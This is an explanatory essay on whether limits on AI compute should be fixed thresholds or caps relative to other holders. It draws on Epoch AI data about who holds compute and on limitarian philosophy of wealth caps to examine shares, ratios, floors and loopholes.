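# Fixed thresholds and relative caps as limits on concentrated compute and power

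## Compute, power and the two kinds of limit

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and limits on compute restrict how much of it one company or country may hold or use. AI developers need a great deal of compute, and only a few holders can afford the largest amounts. Some governments and researchers therefore think the law could limit compute to keep AI from putting too much power in too few hands. Such a limit can be a fixed amount, or it can depend on how much others have. Philosophers have debated the same choice for wealth, and regulators have faced it in banking, radio spectrum and arms control. Compute is awkward to limit because its holders can turn it into other advantages, such as money or military strength, and can buy, sell and rent it.

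Suppose a firm has computing power equal to one million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. It has four rivals of the same size, so it holds a fifth of the total. If the rivals grow to four million each while the firm buys nothing, its share drops to about 6%. If the money then runs out and the rivals shut down most of their chips, leaving 250,000 each, the firm holds half of the total with the same computing power it had at the start.

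Both halves of the story have some basis. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. A firm that bought nothing that year would have lost about two-thirds of its share. On the collapse, Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

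The firm can train the same models and serve the same number of customers throughout. If the worry is that a million H100s are enough to build something dangerous, the bust doesn't change the risk. But the firm's power over other people has grown without its doing anything. Customers and governments could easily go elsewhere when its rivals together had sixteen times its compute, and after the bust they mostly can't.

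Different firms exceed the two kinds of limit. The four rivals exceed a fixed limit of two million H100s during the boom, but the firm never does. With a cap of 30% of the total, the rivals stay within the limit because each holds under a quarter even at the peak, and the firm exceeds it in the bust.

### Chips, operations per second and FLOP

People use "compute" for three quantities: the chips a holder has (a stock), the number of operations those chips perform each second (a rate), and the number of operations that go into one job, such as training a single model (a total). The unit of the total is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early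 2025.

A simple product joins the three:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running

Suppose an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, and the developer achieves 40% of that. A run of Grok 4's size would then take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s, two weeks on a million, and four years on 10,000.

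A limit on one quantity therefore doesn't limit the others. If every training run were capped at 10^26 FLOP, an organization with a million H100s could still finish such a run in three days and complete more than a hundred in a year. It could also use the chips for work the cap doesn't cover, such as inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the size of a run would have left most of the company's compute use unrestricted.

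Counting chips has a different weakness, because chips vary widely in computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10% of the computing power.

Different chips are usually compared by converting them to H100-equivalents, which measure operations per second rather than the number of chips. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

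Even operations per second are an imperfect guide to what a holder can do, because inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running index of its findings, estimates that inference capacity for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A Russian trade report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, though its lead in peak operations is far smaller. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 on a real model, it got about half the predicted output. Still, a regulator who capped operations per second would be limiting a measure that can diverge widely from useful capacity within a year.

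### Power, market share and wealth

Concentration of power here means the ability of one firm, one state or a small group to get its way even when everyone else opposes it. People often use market share or wealth as a proxy because both are measured in numbers.

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Nvidia has little say over what buyers train on its chips once it has sold them. The US government has no comparable share of the chip market, yet in January 2025 it capped exports of compute to most countries, under a rule it later rescinded. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that whichever nation leads in supplying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. She wants that nation to be the United States, so her goal is what a critic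 would call concentration.

Wealth is also an imperfect guide to power. Egan cites the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate committee in 2026 that OpenAI had signed for $300 billion of compute from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, among other deals. She objects that these commitments rest on revenue OpenAI has yet to earn. If she is right, a firm can also get the use of enormous amounts of compute well before it is rich enough to pay for it.

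*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls control over compute the central factor that concentrates power in AI. In support, it cites a finding by Oxford researchers that only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development needs. This is good evidence that compute sits in few places, but it doesn't show that those who hold compute get their way, so the claim about power needs a separate argument.

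### Thresholds, caps, triggers and ceilings

A sufficiency threshold is a limit fixed at an amount judged enough for a stated purpose, regardless of what others hold. If *x* is a holder's compute and *T* is that amount, the rule is *x* ≤ *T*. A comparative cap depends on what others hold. It can restrict a holder's share of everyone's total *X* (*x*/*X* ≤ *s*), the ratio of its holding to someone else's *y* (*x*/*y* ≤ *r*), or the gap between the two (*x* − *y* ≤ *g*). Both kinds have defenders among limitarians, philosophers who think there is an upper limit to how much wealth, or another good, a person may have.

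Comparative caps can give different results depending on whether they limit the gap between holders or the ratio. In the opening case, if each holder is compared with the smallest, a gap cap of one million H100s applies to the rivals in the boom, when they are three million ahead of the firm, but not to the firm in the bust, when it leads by only 750,000. A ratio cap of three applies in both cases, because the larger holder has four times as much each time.

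A fixed threshold and a share cap can set the same limit when a law is written, but they diverge if the world's total compute changes. If *T* is set at a quarter of the world's compute and the total triples within a year, *T* is then about 8% of the total. Relative to the total, a fixed threshold becomes stricter as compute grows and looser as it shrinks, even if nobody amends the law.

The other distinction is between triggers and ceilings. A trigger is a level above which duties such as reporting or audits apply, though growth is still allowed. A ceiling is a level that a holder may not exceed. The compute thresholds now in AI law, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are triggers, while the export caps of January 2025 were ceilings. The two are easy to confuse because both set a number, but a trigger restrains a powerful firm only as much as the attached duties do. Evidence that a trigger works smoothly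 is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling at the same level would.

The examples below are inventions, chosen for plainness.

| | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency threshold** | A firm with more than two million H100-equivalents must report its holdings every year. | No firm may have more than two million H100-equivalents. |
| **Comparative cap** | A firm with more than 30% of the world's AI compute must admit outside auditors. | No firm may have more than 30% of the world's AI compute. |

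### Who holds AI compute now

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from company disclosures, analysts' reports and data on large sites. They are for the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly, because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months.

Google owned the most AI computing power, with around five million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that is Google's own TPU chips, estimated at 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The total is uncertain because chips take months to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running.

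Owners and users are often different companies. When a developer rents from a cloud company (a firm that hires out computing power), Epoch AI credits the compute to the cloud company, and its separate estimates of use look like this:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
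| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, plus some renting |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes, a parent company's chips also serve outside customers and other internal work. The ranking of the largest users could easily be wrong. The medians add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of all chips in service if the total was 16 million and just over half if it was 12 million.

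The effect of any limit depends on whether it applies to owning compute or using it. A ceiling of one million H100-equivalents on ownership would bind Google and Meta but not OpenAI, which is probably the largest user among the developers. Rivals also rent compute from each other. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres.

A country's share of AI compute depends heavily on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes compute they rent abroad, as well as smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to a little over 8%. The same index also counts chips by where they end up, regardless of who owns them. By that measure,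 the United States received 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%. An older Epoch AI count of large clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such cluster data as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque.

Compute can also be measured by counting sites. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, drawing on an Oxford University report, says American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, which makes the Chinese share nearly 30%. This count ignores the size of hubs, which varies enormously. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. China could be well under or well over a 20% cap on any one country's share, depending on which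 of these measures the law adopted.

Use of compute may also be concentrating faster than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, reaching about 80% within five years. If the same growth rates applied to OpenAI alone, starting from about 11% of the larger estimate of running compute, it would pass a fixed limit of two million H100-equivalents in just over a month and a 30% share cap after about three and a half years.

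## Limits fixed at what is enough

Before choosing a number for a sufficiency threshold, regulators have to decide what the compute is enough for, and people can mean very different things by "enough." They may mean enough for the holder's own legitimate purposes, which gives an upper limit. A company that needs 400,000 H100s to serve its customers may have that many but no more. They may mean enough for everyone, which gives a floor, such as 500 H100s for every university. Or they may mean enough to be dangerous, which gives a hazard line. Perhaps 100,000 chips running for a few months could train a model that helps someone build a weapon, so nobody should reach that amount of compute without supervision.

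In this example, a company could stay within its upper limit and still have four times the compute it needs to train the dangerous model. The numbers are only illustrations, but the real ones are also independent of each other and change for different reasons. A company needs more compute when it gains customers. Better training methods lower the hazard line because the same model then takes fewer operations, while the floor rises if useful research starts to require larger models. The FLOP thresholds now in AI law are hazard lines. A floor doesn't stop anyone, including the largest holder, from acquiring more compute.

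### Robeyns's riches line

The best-known argument for limiting people to what they need is about money. In the essay *Having Too Much* (2023, first published in 2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues that in the world as it is, nobody may have more resources than a person needs to flourish fully. She calls this limit the riches line and the money above it surplus money.

To find the line, a community would first agree on the material conditions of a good life, such as health, housing, education and mobility, and on how much of each a person can reasonably claim. Mobility might mean a decent car or good public transport, but not a private jet. The line is what all this would cost a typical person, and Robeyns uses €200,000 a year as an illustration. To compare a household with the line, she counts its income from all sources, plus the yearly payment it could get by exchanging its assets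 for an annuity. She subtracts taxes and the costs of earning, and adjusts for household size and for needs such as those of disabled people. Donations to political campaigns don't reduce the total, because the giver still decides what the money is for.

The riches line can differ between countries and centuries, but it doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed. Robeyns rejects definitions such as "the richest 10%". If Sweden found oil and gave every citizen another €20,000 a year, the number of rich Swedes by that definition would stay the same, which she finds implausible. A hungry refugee who owns a knife may also be better off than everyone around her without being rich. Both examples are about what "rich" means and don't show how to limit power. The refugee is an awkward case for a fixed limit on power, since the only person in a camp with a knife may have a lot of power over the others.

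Robeyns gives two arguments for the limit. One is that surplus money adds nothing to its owner's flourishing, so it has "zero moral weight" and ought to go towards urgent needs such as relieving poverty. This is an argument about waste, so applied to compute it would count against idle chips, whoever owned them, but would have little force against a dominant firm that put every chip to good use.

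### The argument from political equality

The other argument is about power. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, gives its outline, and with Robeyns's supporting claims added it goes like this:

1. Political equality requires that nobody has more political influence just because they are richer.
2. Rich people can turn money into political influence.
3. They are likely to do so, because spending surplus money costs them nothing in flourishing.
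4. Formal rules can weaken this effect but can't remove it.
5. So anyone who values political equality has a reason to limit surplus money.

Robeyns bases the second premise on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's account of four ways that money brings political influence. Donors get favours from the politicians they fund. Money helps decide who can run for office. Rich people can shape opinion through media companies, lobbyists and think tanks. The owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government tightens its rules.

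The fourth premise matters most, because if it were false, a good campaign-finance law could protect democracy without taking anyone's wealth. Robeyns considers such laws, public broadcasting, and Dean Machin's proposal to make the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on their excess wealth and the loss of some political rights. She answers that a rich person without a vote can still fund a think tank and may know government officials from school. She concludes that formal rules work "only to a limited extent".

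Robeyns is probably right that some influence would get past any set of rules, but she doesn't estimate how much. In a later passage on taxes, she allows that any inequality of influence that remained after strong reforms might be too small to worry about, and calls this an empirical question. A version of the argument for compute would need its own evidence that audits, access rules and competition law can't restrain a dominant holder.

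The premises also don't fully support the particular line Robeyns draws. Icardi (2023), in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, follows the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben-Shahar in pointing out that a person may be able to buy outsized influence before reaching the riches line, because some people would rather have political power than a comfortable life. The amount that lets someone flourish is different from the amount that lets someone dominate, and we can't know in advance which is higher.

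Two other critics, Alexandru Volacu and Adelin-Costin Dumitru, object that people below the limit can pool their money. In a society where everyone has €100,000, some will spend it on holidays while a group of activists puts theirs into politics. Timmer replies that limits are only a partial means to political equality and should work alongside other measures. This reply seems fair for wealth, since it takes thousands of people with €100,000 each to match one billionaire. It is less reassuring for compute, because a few companies own most of it. Even under a strict limit, some of them could combine an enormous amount in a joint venture.

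### What Robeyns changed, and what kind of principle a limit is

In the original essay, the riches line was also the level above which the state should take money away. *Why Limitarianism?* (Robeyns 2023, first published in 2022) separates the two. The riches line is still the point at which more money stops adding to flourishing. The limitarian threshold is the level nobody should exceed, and it can be higher or lower depending on its purpose. A threshold meant to protect democracy could differ from one meant to pay for urgent needs.

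Robeyns made part of this change in response to Robert Huseby, who had argued that inequality, not surplus wealth, endangers political equality. She agrees that large inequalities cause the damage, and says this may be a reason to adopt a relative threshold. She still thinks surplus money deserves special attention, because its owners can spend huge sums on politics without becoming meaningfully worse off.

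She also calls limitarianism itself a comparative and relational notion. If a nuclear war killed everyone except one billionaire, she says, the limit wouldn't apply, because there would be nobody to compare the survivor with. This is consistent with a fixed riches line if the presence of other people determines whether there should be a limit, and flourishing determines where it is set. But she accepts that when the purpose is to protect political equality, comparison may also determine where the limit is set. Timmer is more direct in *Limitarianism* (2021), writing that the threshold should take into account how much the rich have compared to others, because this is partly why they can undermine democracy.

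Timmer also defends two modest readings of what kind of principle a limit could be. He rejects a stronger reading, that a limit describes an ideally just society, because exceeding the limit wouldn't be unjust if nobody were poor and money couldn't buy influence.

One view is that a limit is a mid-level principle, which connects moral theory to practical circumstances. People who disagree about why poverty is bad can still agree to tax great fortunes to reduce it. Similarly, someone worried about monopoly and someone worried about military coups could back the same ceiling on compute. A mid-level principle can be useful even if several deeper principles would support it, which helps answer the complaint that other principles already make limitarianism unnecessary. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* lists this complaint among the main challenges to limitarianism. A mid-level principle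 also has to be weighed against others, so a ceiling that prevented a lot of useful research might be rejected.

The other reading treats a limit as a presumption, like the presumption of innocence. When we don't know which distribution is just, we should assume that any distribution with people above the threshold is unjust until someone shows otherwise. Timmer imagines dividing four goods between Adam and Eve without knowing what either deserves. An even split can be wrong by at most two goods for each of them, whereas giving Adam all four can be wrong by four. A limit of three goods each rules out only the splits that give one person everything. It is a cautious rule for people who lack information, and new information can override it. For instance, if letting Eve have four would also leave Adam better off, Timmer thinks that could be a good reason to allow it. In *Presumptive Limitarianism*,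 Timmer later accepted that some of Huseby's objections required him to revise his defence.

A presumption against exceeding the limit would suit a regulator who can count chips but can't tell what a company will do with them. A company could exceed the limit if it showed that the extra compute was safe and left others free to compete. That would make the limit less strict, since a company could get past it by persuading the regulator, and the largest companies can afford the most persuasive experts.

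### Firms and states

Robeyns (2025) still applies her limit to what each person can possess, but most AI compute belongs to companies. *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, warns of "corporate capture", in which the owners of large corporations control political decisions. A cap on personal wealth might force Google's founders to sell shares, and spreading those shares among more people could reduce the founders' personal influence, but Google would still control the compute in its data centres.

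*Corporate Limitarianism* argues for extending the limit to companies, noting that the US Supreme Court has ruled that corporations have free speech rights. The claims about influence also apply well to companies, since they lobby and threaten to leave, and one of the four routes from money to power was already about firms.

The claims about flourishing don't carry over to compute. A person with three houses gets little from a fourth, but an AI developer with a million chips can use another million to train larger models, run more experiments or serve more customers. There is no obvious point at which more chips stop being useful. The claims fit states even less well. If a government wants compute for defence, how much is enough depends on what its adversaries have, so even a limit based on its own needs would be a relative one.

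A regulator could decide for itself what each company's compute must be enough for, such as serving its existing customers. But then the company with the most customers would get the highest limit, and the rule would protect existing concentration. If the regulator instead gave every company the same limit, that limit would no longer be based on any company's needs.

A limit can be justified even if the holder would still benefit from having more. Timmer gives three possible reasons for treating wealth as surplus. It may have no moral value for its holder. It may have some value, but less than another concern that always takes priority. Or it may be outweighed only in practice, in a world with as much poverty as ours. Only the first reason requires the holder to have enough already. A government could accept that a million more chips would benefit a company and its customers, and still refuse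 to allow the chips because of the power they would give the company over everyone else.

This version works for firms and states, but "enough" now means the most a company can hold before there is a danger that it will dominate other people, which makes the limit a hazard line. The amount that lets a company dominate others could depend on how much those others have. This is much less true of the amount needed to train a model that could help build a weapon.

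The premise about political equality needs adjusting too, because citizens have a claim to equal political influence but companies don't. Icardi uses a different ideal, the neo-republican philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom, in which a person is free if nobody else has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with her choices. Citizens could object that a company or a foreign state has this capacity over them without claiming to be its equal.

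The complaint applies even when no one actually interferes. Icardi imagines a very rich man, Apolitico, who has no interest in politics, and a poorer man, Politico, who spends everything he has on it. Politico ends up with more influence, but Icardi says Apolitico still dominates him, because Apolitico could outspend him whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, a company with most of the world's compute would be a problem even if it had never put pressure on anyone.

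### A floor for everyone

Sufficientarians, who think justice is mainly about everyone having enough, have a good reason to think a government could leave the largest holders alone and make sure that everyone else has enough. Icardi sets out Dumitru's version of their argument. A person who has enough to support herself doesn't need to please anyone to get by. Once everyone is in that position, Dumitru argues, the remaining inequalities no longer involve domination.

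The idea is attractive for compute. A hospital that can run its AI models on a public machine can refuse to pay if a cloud company doubles its prices. A university with its own chips can study the flaws of a commercial model without asking the developer to fund the work.

Icardi replies, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that richer citizens could still spend more on politics and would have a much better chance of getting their way. Robeyns likewise says that giving poor people more money "will not solve much" for political equality, because they will mostly use it to live better and can only make small donations. Icardi also considers a wealthy investor who threatens to move capital abroad if taxes rise. The threat works because the investor has so much more than others, and is just as effective when everyone else has a decent income. An AI company that threatens to build its next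 data centre in another country has the same kind of leverage, whether or not the local university has a supercomputer.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. A floor helps people who depend on a single supplier by giving them an alternative. It does little about the power a company gets from being able to do things nobody else can, or from investments a government is afraid to lose.

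How much a floor reduces inequality also depends on the measure. Robeyns gives an example with three classes that have 10, 30 and 60 units of wealth, and a poverty line of 20. A government can bring the poorest class up to the line by taking five units from each of the richer classes, which leaves 20, 25 and 55, or by taking all ten from the top, which leaves 20, 30 and 50. She uses the example to show that setting a floor leaves open who should pay for it. In both cases, the top class goes from having six times as much as the bottom to less than three times as much, so a floor can bring a society much closer to meeting a cap on that ratio. But the top class's share of total wealth only falls from 60% to 55% or 50%.

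Public compute is far too small to have even that effect. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in 2025, gives researchers access to 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with roughly the peak computing power of an H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of that year. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven years on the whole machine at the efficiency assumed earlier.

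Researchers can still do a great deal with 5,000 chips, including testing models that other people have trained. Whether that is enough depends on what the floor is for. A fixed amount could serve people for some time if they only need to run and study good models. But if they need to compete with the leading developers, the floor has to rise whenever those developers buy more chips, so it becomes relative to what others hold.

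A floor that high would also conflict with the hazard line. If every university could train a model close to the best in the world, and such a model could help someone build a weapon, the government would be spreading the danger along with the power. It could instead keep control of the machines and approve each project, but then researchers would again depend on someone else's permission, in this case the government's.

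## Limits fixed by comparison with other holders

When the right amount depends on what others have, lawmakers can set the limit relative to others' holdings. In *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds*, Harel Ben-Shahar (2024) argues for a relative limit on wealth. She supports an upper limit but disagrees with where Robeyns sets it.

### Matching the limit to its purpose

Harel Ben-Shahar starts from the view that a limit should suit its purpose. If the aim is to protect political equality, the limit should be roughly where wealth begins to threaten it, not at the riches line, since many people who flourish fully couldn't, for example, fund a think tank. But the match needn't be exact. House prices, taxes and ordinary trade constantly change the ideal level, so she sees advantages in a rough limit that lasts.

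She then argues that political influence depends on having more resources than one's opponents. A rich man who buys a newspaper gains little if his opponents can easily buy one too. On this view, the danger comes from the gap between people's resources, and the amount any one person has matters only because it affects that gap.

Her example uses two small societies. Suppose people flourish fully once they have 100 units of wealth, and political equality breaks down when the richest have 25 times as much as the poorest. In one society the poor have 5 units and the rich 125. In the other the poor have 3 and the rich 75. The ratio is 25 to 1 in both, so both have the same political problem. A fixed line at 100 affects only the first, because nobody in the second has that much, while a ratio limit affects both. (She actually writes that the danger begins above 25, but then neither society would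 be in danger, so the example needs it to begin at exactly 25.)

A fixed limit can also restrict people who pose no threat. If poor people had 50 units each and rich people had 150, a limit of 100 would take a third of each rich person's wealth, even though the rich have only three times as much as the poor.

The example can't settle the matter, since it assumes that the danger depends on the ratio. That assumption seems right for an election campaign, where each side tries to outspend the other, but less right for the think tank. If founding one costs 100 units, the rich in the second society can't afford to, however poor their neighbours are. *Enlarging Political Imagination*, an article on money in politics, takes the more careful view that the power that comes with wealth depends on both the difference between people and the absolute amount.

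Compute matters in both absolute and relative terms. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes the same number of operations whether or not anyone else can afford one, but a company's power over its customers depends a lot on how much capacity its rivals have.

Harel Ben-Shahar can accept this, because she describes limitarianism as a family of principles, each with its own reason and threshold. She allows that an environmental reason might call for a fixed threshold. By the same logic, a government could set a fixed ceiling on dangerous training runs and a comparative cap on total holdings, and companies would have to obey both.

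Robeyns's other reason for taxing the rich is that some people have urgent needs. Harel Ben-Shahar argues that this reason is comparative too, because what counts as urgent depends on what is widely available. Nobody suffered an injustice by lacking electricity or vaccines before they existed, but people who lack them now often do. She admits no particular ratio follows from this, but it does suggest that a limit based on need would have to change as other people's lives improve, even if the law expressed it as a fixed sum.

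### Gaps, shares and ratios

Of the three forms of comparative cap, Harel Ben-Shahar finds the gap cap the simplest but doubts that it can stand alone, because deciding whether the rich may earn $2 million or $5 million more than the poorest person requires looking at what average and poor people earn. A share cap singles out the very rich, but it can miss some of them in a country with a large, prosperous middle class, because that class's wealth makes everyone else's share smaller. A ratio cap might allow the rich 20 times as much as the poorest person, or 10 times the average. She considers both shares and ratios promising, and says the choice should depend on models of how each would work in a given society.

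Shares and ratios can disagree badly. Here are two invented markets for AI chips:

| Market | Holders | Largest holder's share | Largest holding compared with smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | One with 4 million chips, 17 with 2 million each, ten with 200,000 each | 10% | 20 to 1 |
| Narrow | Three with 4 million chips each | 33% | 1 to 1 |

Suppose one proposed law sets a share cap, which limits each holder to 30% of the total, and another sets a ratio cap, which limits each holder to ten times what the smallest holder has. In the crowded market, the largest firm breaks the ratio cap but stays well under the share cap. In the narrow market, all three firms break the share cap and none breaks the ratio cap.

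Harel Ben-Shahar thinks the second kind of disagreement is unlikely in practice, because a small group can own most of a country's wealth only if its members have many times more than most people. This is reasonable for a country of millions, but compute has few large owners. If the law compared only the largest companies with each other, the ratios between them could be modest even if five companies held most of the chips.

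Choosing whom to compare holders with is harder for compute than for wealth. Most companies and many countries own almost no AI chips, and if a cap were a multiple of the smallest holding, counting a company with no chips would prevent anyone else from owning any. A law would have to leave out small holders, or use the average or the next-largest holder instead.

A cap on the ratio to the smallest holder also leaves a loophole, because a firm can meet it by buying the smallest holders. In the crowded market, suppose the largest firm buys all ten small ones. It now has 6 million chips and the smallest remaining firm has 2 million, so the ratio has dropped from 20 to 3, even though the largest firm's share has risen from 10% to 15%. A ratio to the next-largest holder would instead rise with the purchase, from 2 to 3.

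### A ratio of 29 to 1

Caranti and Alì (2021), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, propose that nobody in the United States should have an income, after taxes and benefits, of more than 29 times the average income of the poorest fifth of the population. If that average were $15,000, the limit would be $435,000. They want a separate ratio for wealth, which is more unequally distributed than income and, they think, has more effect on political power.

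Proportional justice aims to prevent material domination, which is when the distribution of income and wealth gives richer groups a significantly bigger share of influence over legislation, especially over a society's basic laws and institutions. On this view, money can also buy influence just below the riches line, and influence becomes easier to afford as people get richer.

Caranti and Alì set conditions for choosing the ratio. Evidence about money and political influence should determine which groups to compare. The bottom group should be small, so that its average doesn't hide people who are much poorer. The choice should also account for public services, since the same income goes further in a country with free schools and healthcare. The limit should be only as strict as necessary to prevent domination, and it needn't give everyone equal influence.

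Alì and Caranti (2021) derive the ratio in *How much economic inequality is fair in liberal democracies?* and call such a definition approximate but not arbitrary. For evidence about the United States, they rely mainly on a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which they read as showing that the richest tenth of Americans have the predominant influence on policy.

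The evidence supports the general worry much better than it supports the specific ratio of 29. Knowing that the richest tenth dominates policy doesn't show how much poorer they would have to be before they stopped. The ratio also depends on which groups we compare, and Caranti and Alì acknowledge that comparing the top 10% with the bottom 50% is very different from comparing the top 1% with the bottom 20%. They accept that any exact limit will seem odd near the edge, where 28.9999 times the average is allowed and 29.0001 times is not, but they point out that tax brackets have the same problem.

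To set a relative cap on compute, a regulator would need to know how a company's influence grows with its lead. It might grow steadily, or it might jump when customers lose their last good alternative. The cap should be just below the jump if there is one, but if there isn't, any number will be partly a guess.

### How many holders a share cap needs

A share cap, unlike a ratio cap, can only be met if there are enough holders. If each of *n* holders has at most a share *s*, together they have at most *n* × *s*. Their shares must add up to 100%, so *n* must be at least 1/*s*. A cap of 30% therefore needs at least four holders, and a cap of 20% needs at least five. A cap of 5%, which one proposal for AI compute would set, needs at least twenty.

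If there are fewer than twenty holders, they cannot all comply with a 5% cap. Nineteen equal companies have about 5.3% each. If all of them scrapped half their chips, they would still have 5.3% each, because the total would halve too. They could all comply only if a new holder entered. If twenty companies had 5% each and one went bankrupt and shut down its chips, the other nineteen would immediately exceed the cap without having bought anything.

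A 5% cap would also be a drastic change. The five largest owners had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and under the cap they could have at most 25% between them. Nearly half of the world's AI compute would have to move to new owners unless the total grew very quickly.

Twenty owners won't necessarily make twenty independent decisions. Eleven companies with 5% each control 55% of the total, and under a 30% cap two companies can control 60%. They might agree on prices, refuse the same customer or lobby together against a law. They could also share a major investor, or all be in one country whose government can give them orders. A share cap makes it harder for one company to dominate alone, and the lower the cap, the more companies have to cooperate to get the same result. This offers some protection, because larger groups find it harder to agree and to keep a secret. But the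 cap can't replace rules against collusion, and the law has to count companies under common control as one holder.

### Whether leaders would help others grow

A comparative cap seems to have an advantage over a fixed one because it lets the leader keep growing as long as others keep up. This matters for wealth because of what philosophers call the incentives objection. If the state takes everything above a fixed line, people near the line have little reason to produce more, and there may be less money to help the poor. Harel Ben-Shahar expects that rich people under a comparative limit would pay their workers more and help the worst-off in other ways, since this would raise the limit on their own wealth. Caranti and Alì make a similar argument and suggest that governments could meet the ratio partly through policies that promote full employment.

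The best example is a March 2016 Israeli law on pay in banks, insurers and investment companies. It limits senior managers' pay to 35 times the lowest salary in the company, counting contract workers. Companies also can't deduct pay above 2.5 million shekels, about $650,000, from their taxable income. According to Harel Ben-Shahar, the most notable result was that contract workers' wages went up, which let managers keep their high salaries.

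The mechanism is plausible. If a bank raises its lowest salary by 1,000 shekels a year, each manager's limit rises by 35,000. Managers have a say in what the contract workers earn, and shareholders pay for both. Including contract workers also stops a bank from raising its lowest salary on paper by moving its cleaners to an outside contractor.

But Harel Ben-Shahar gives no wage figures or study, so her account is weak evidence that the ratio raised wages, let alone by how much. Wages might have risen anyway, and the tax rule could have affected managers' pay too. Once the lowest salary reaches about 71,400 shekels a year, 35 times that salary equals the tax rule's fixed threshold of 2.5 million. Raising the lowest salary further only makes room for pay that the company can't deduct. Isolating the ratio's effect would require comparing low-paid workers in these companies with similar workers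 elsewhere, before and after the law. Other countries may not offer much help, since Swiss voters rejected a similar proposal in a referendum.

Even if the Israeli law worked exactly as she says, the lesson might not apply to compute. Unlike a bank's managers and cleaners, AI companies compete with each other. A leading company that wanted permission to grow would have a reason to strengthen another holder, and the safest choice would be one that depended on it.

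Suppose a law lets the leader have up to three times as many chips as the next-largest company. The leader has 3 million and its rival has 1 million. If the leader wants 6 million for its own use, the rival must have 2 million. The leader could wait for the rival to buy another million, or it could buy a million extra chips itself and rent them to the rival for a year at a time. If the law counts chips by user, the ratio is then 6 to 2 and the leader complies. But if the leader takes its chips back at the end of the year, the ratio becomes 7 to 1. The rival knows this, so it may hesitate to undercut the leader's prices or complain to the regulator.

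A developer that rents compute from a larger company isn't necessarily controlled by it. Anthropic rents chips from Google but competes with Google's own AI developer, and it could turn to Amazon, from which it also rents. A rival's independence depends on how many suppliers it has, how long its contracts last and whether it also owns chips. To reward leaders only for strengthening real rivals, a cap would have to exclude from the rivals' totals any compute that the leader could take back.

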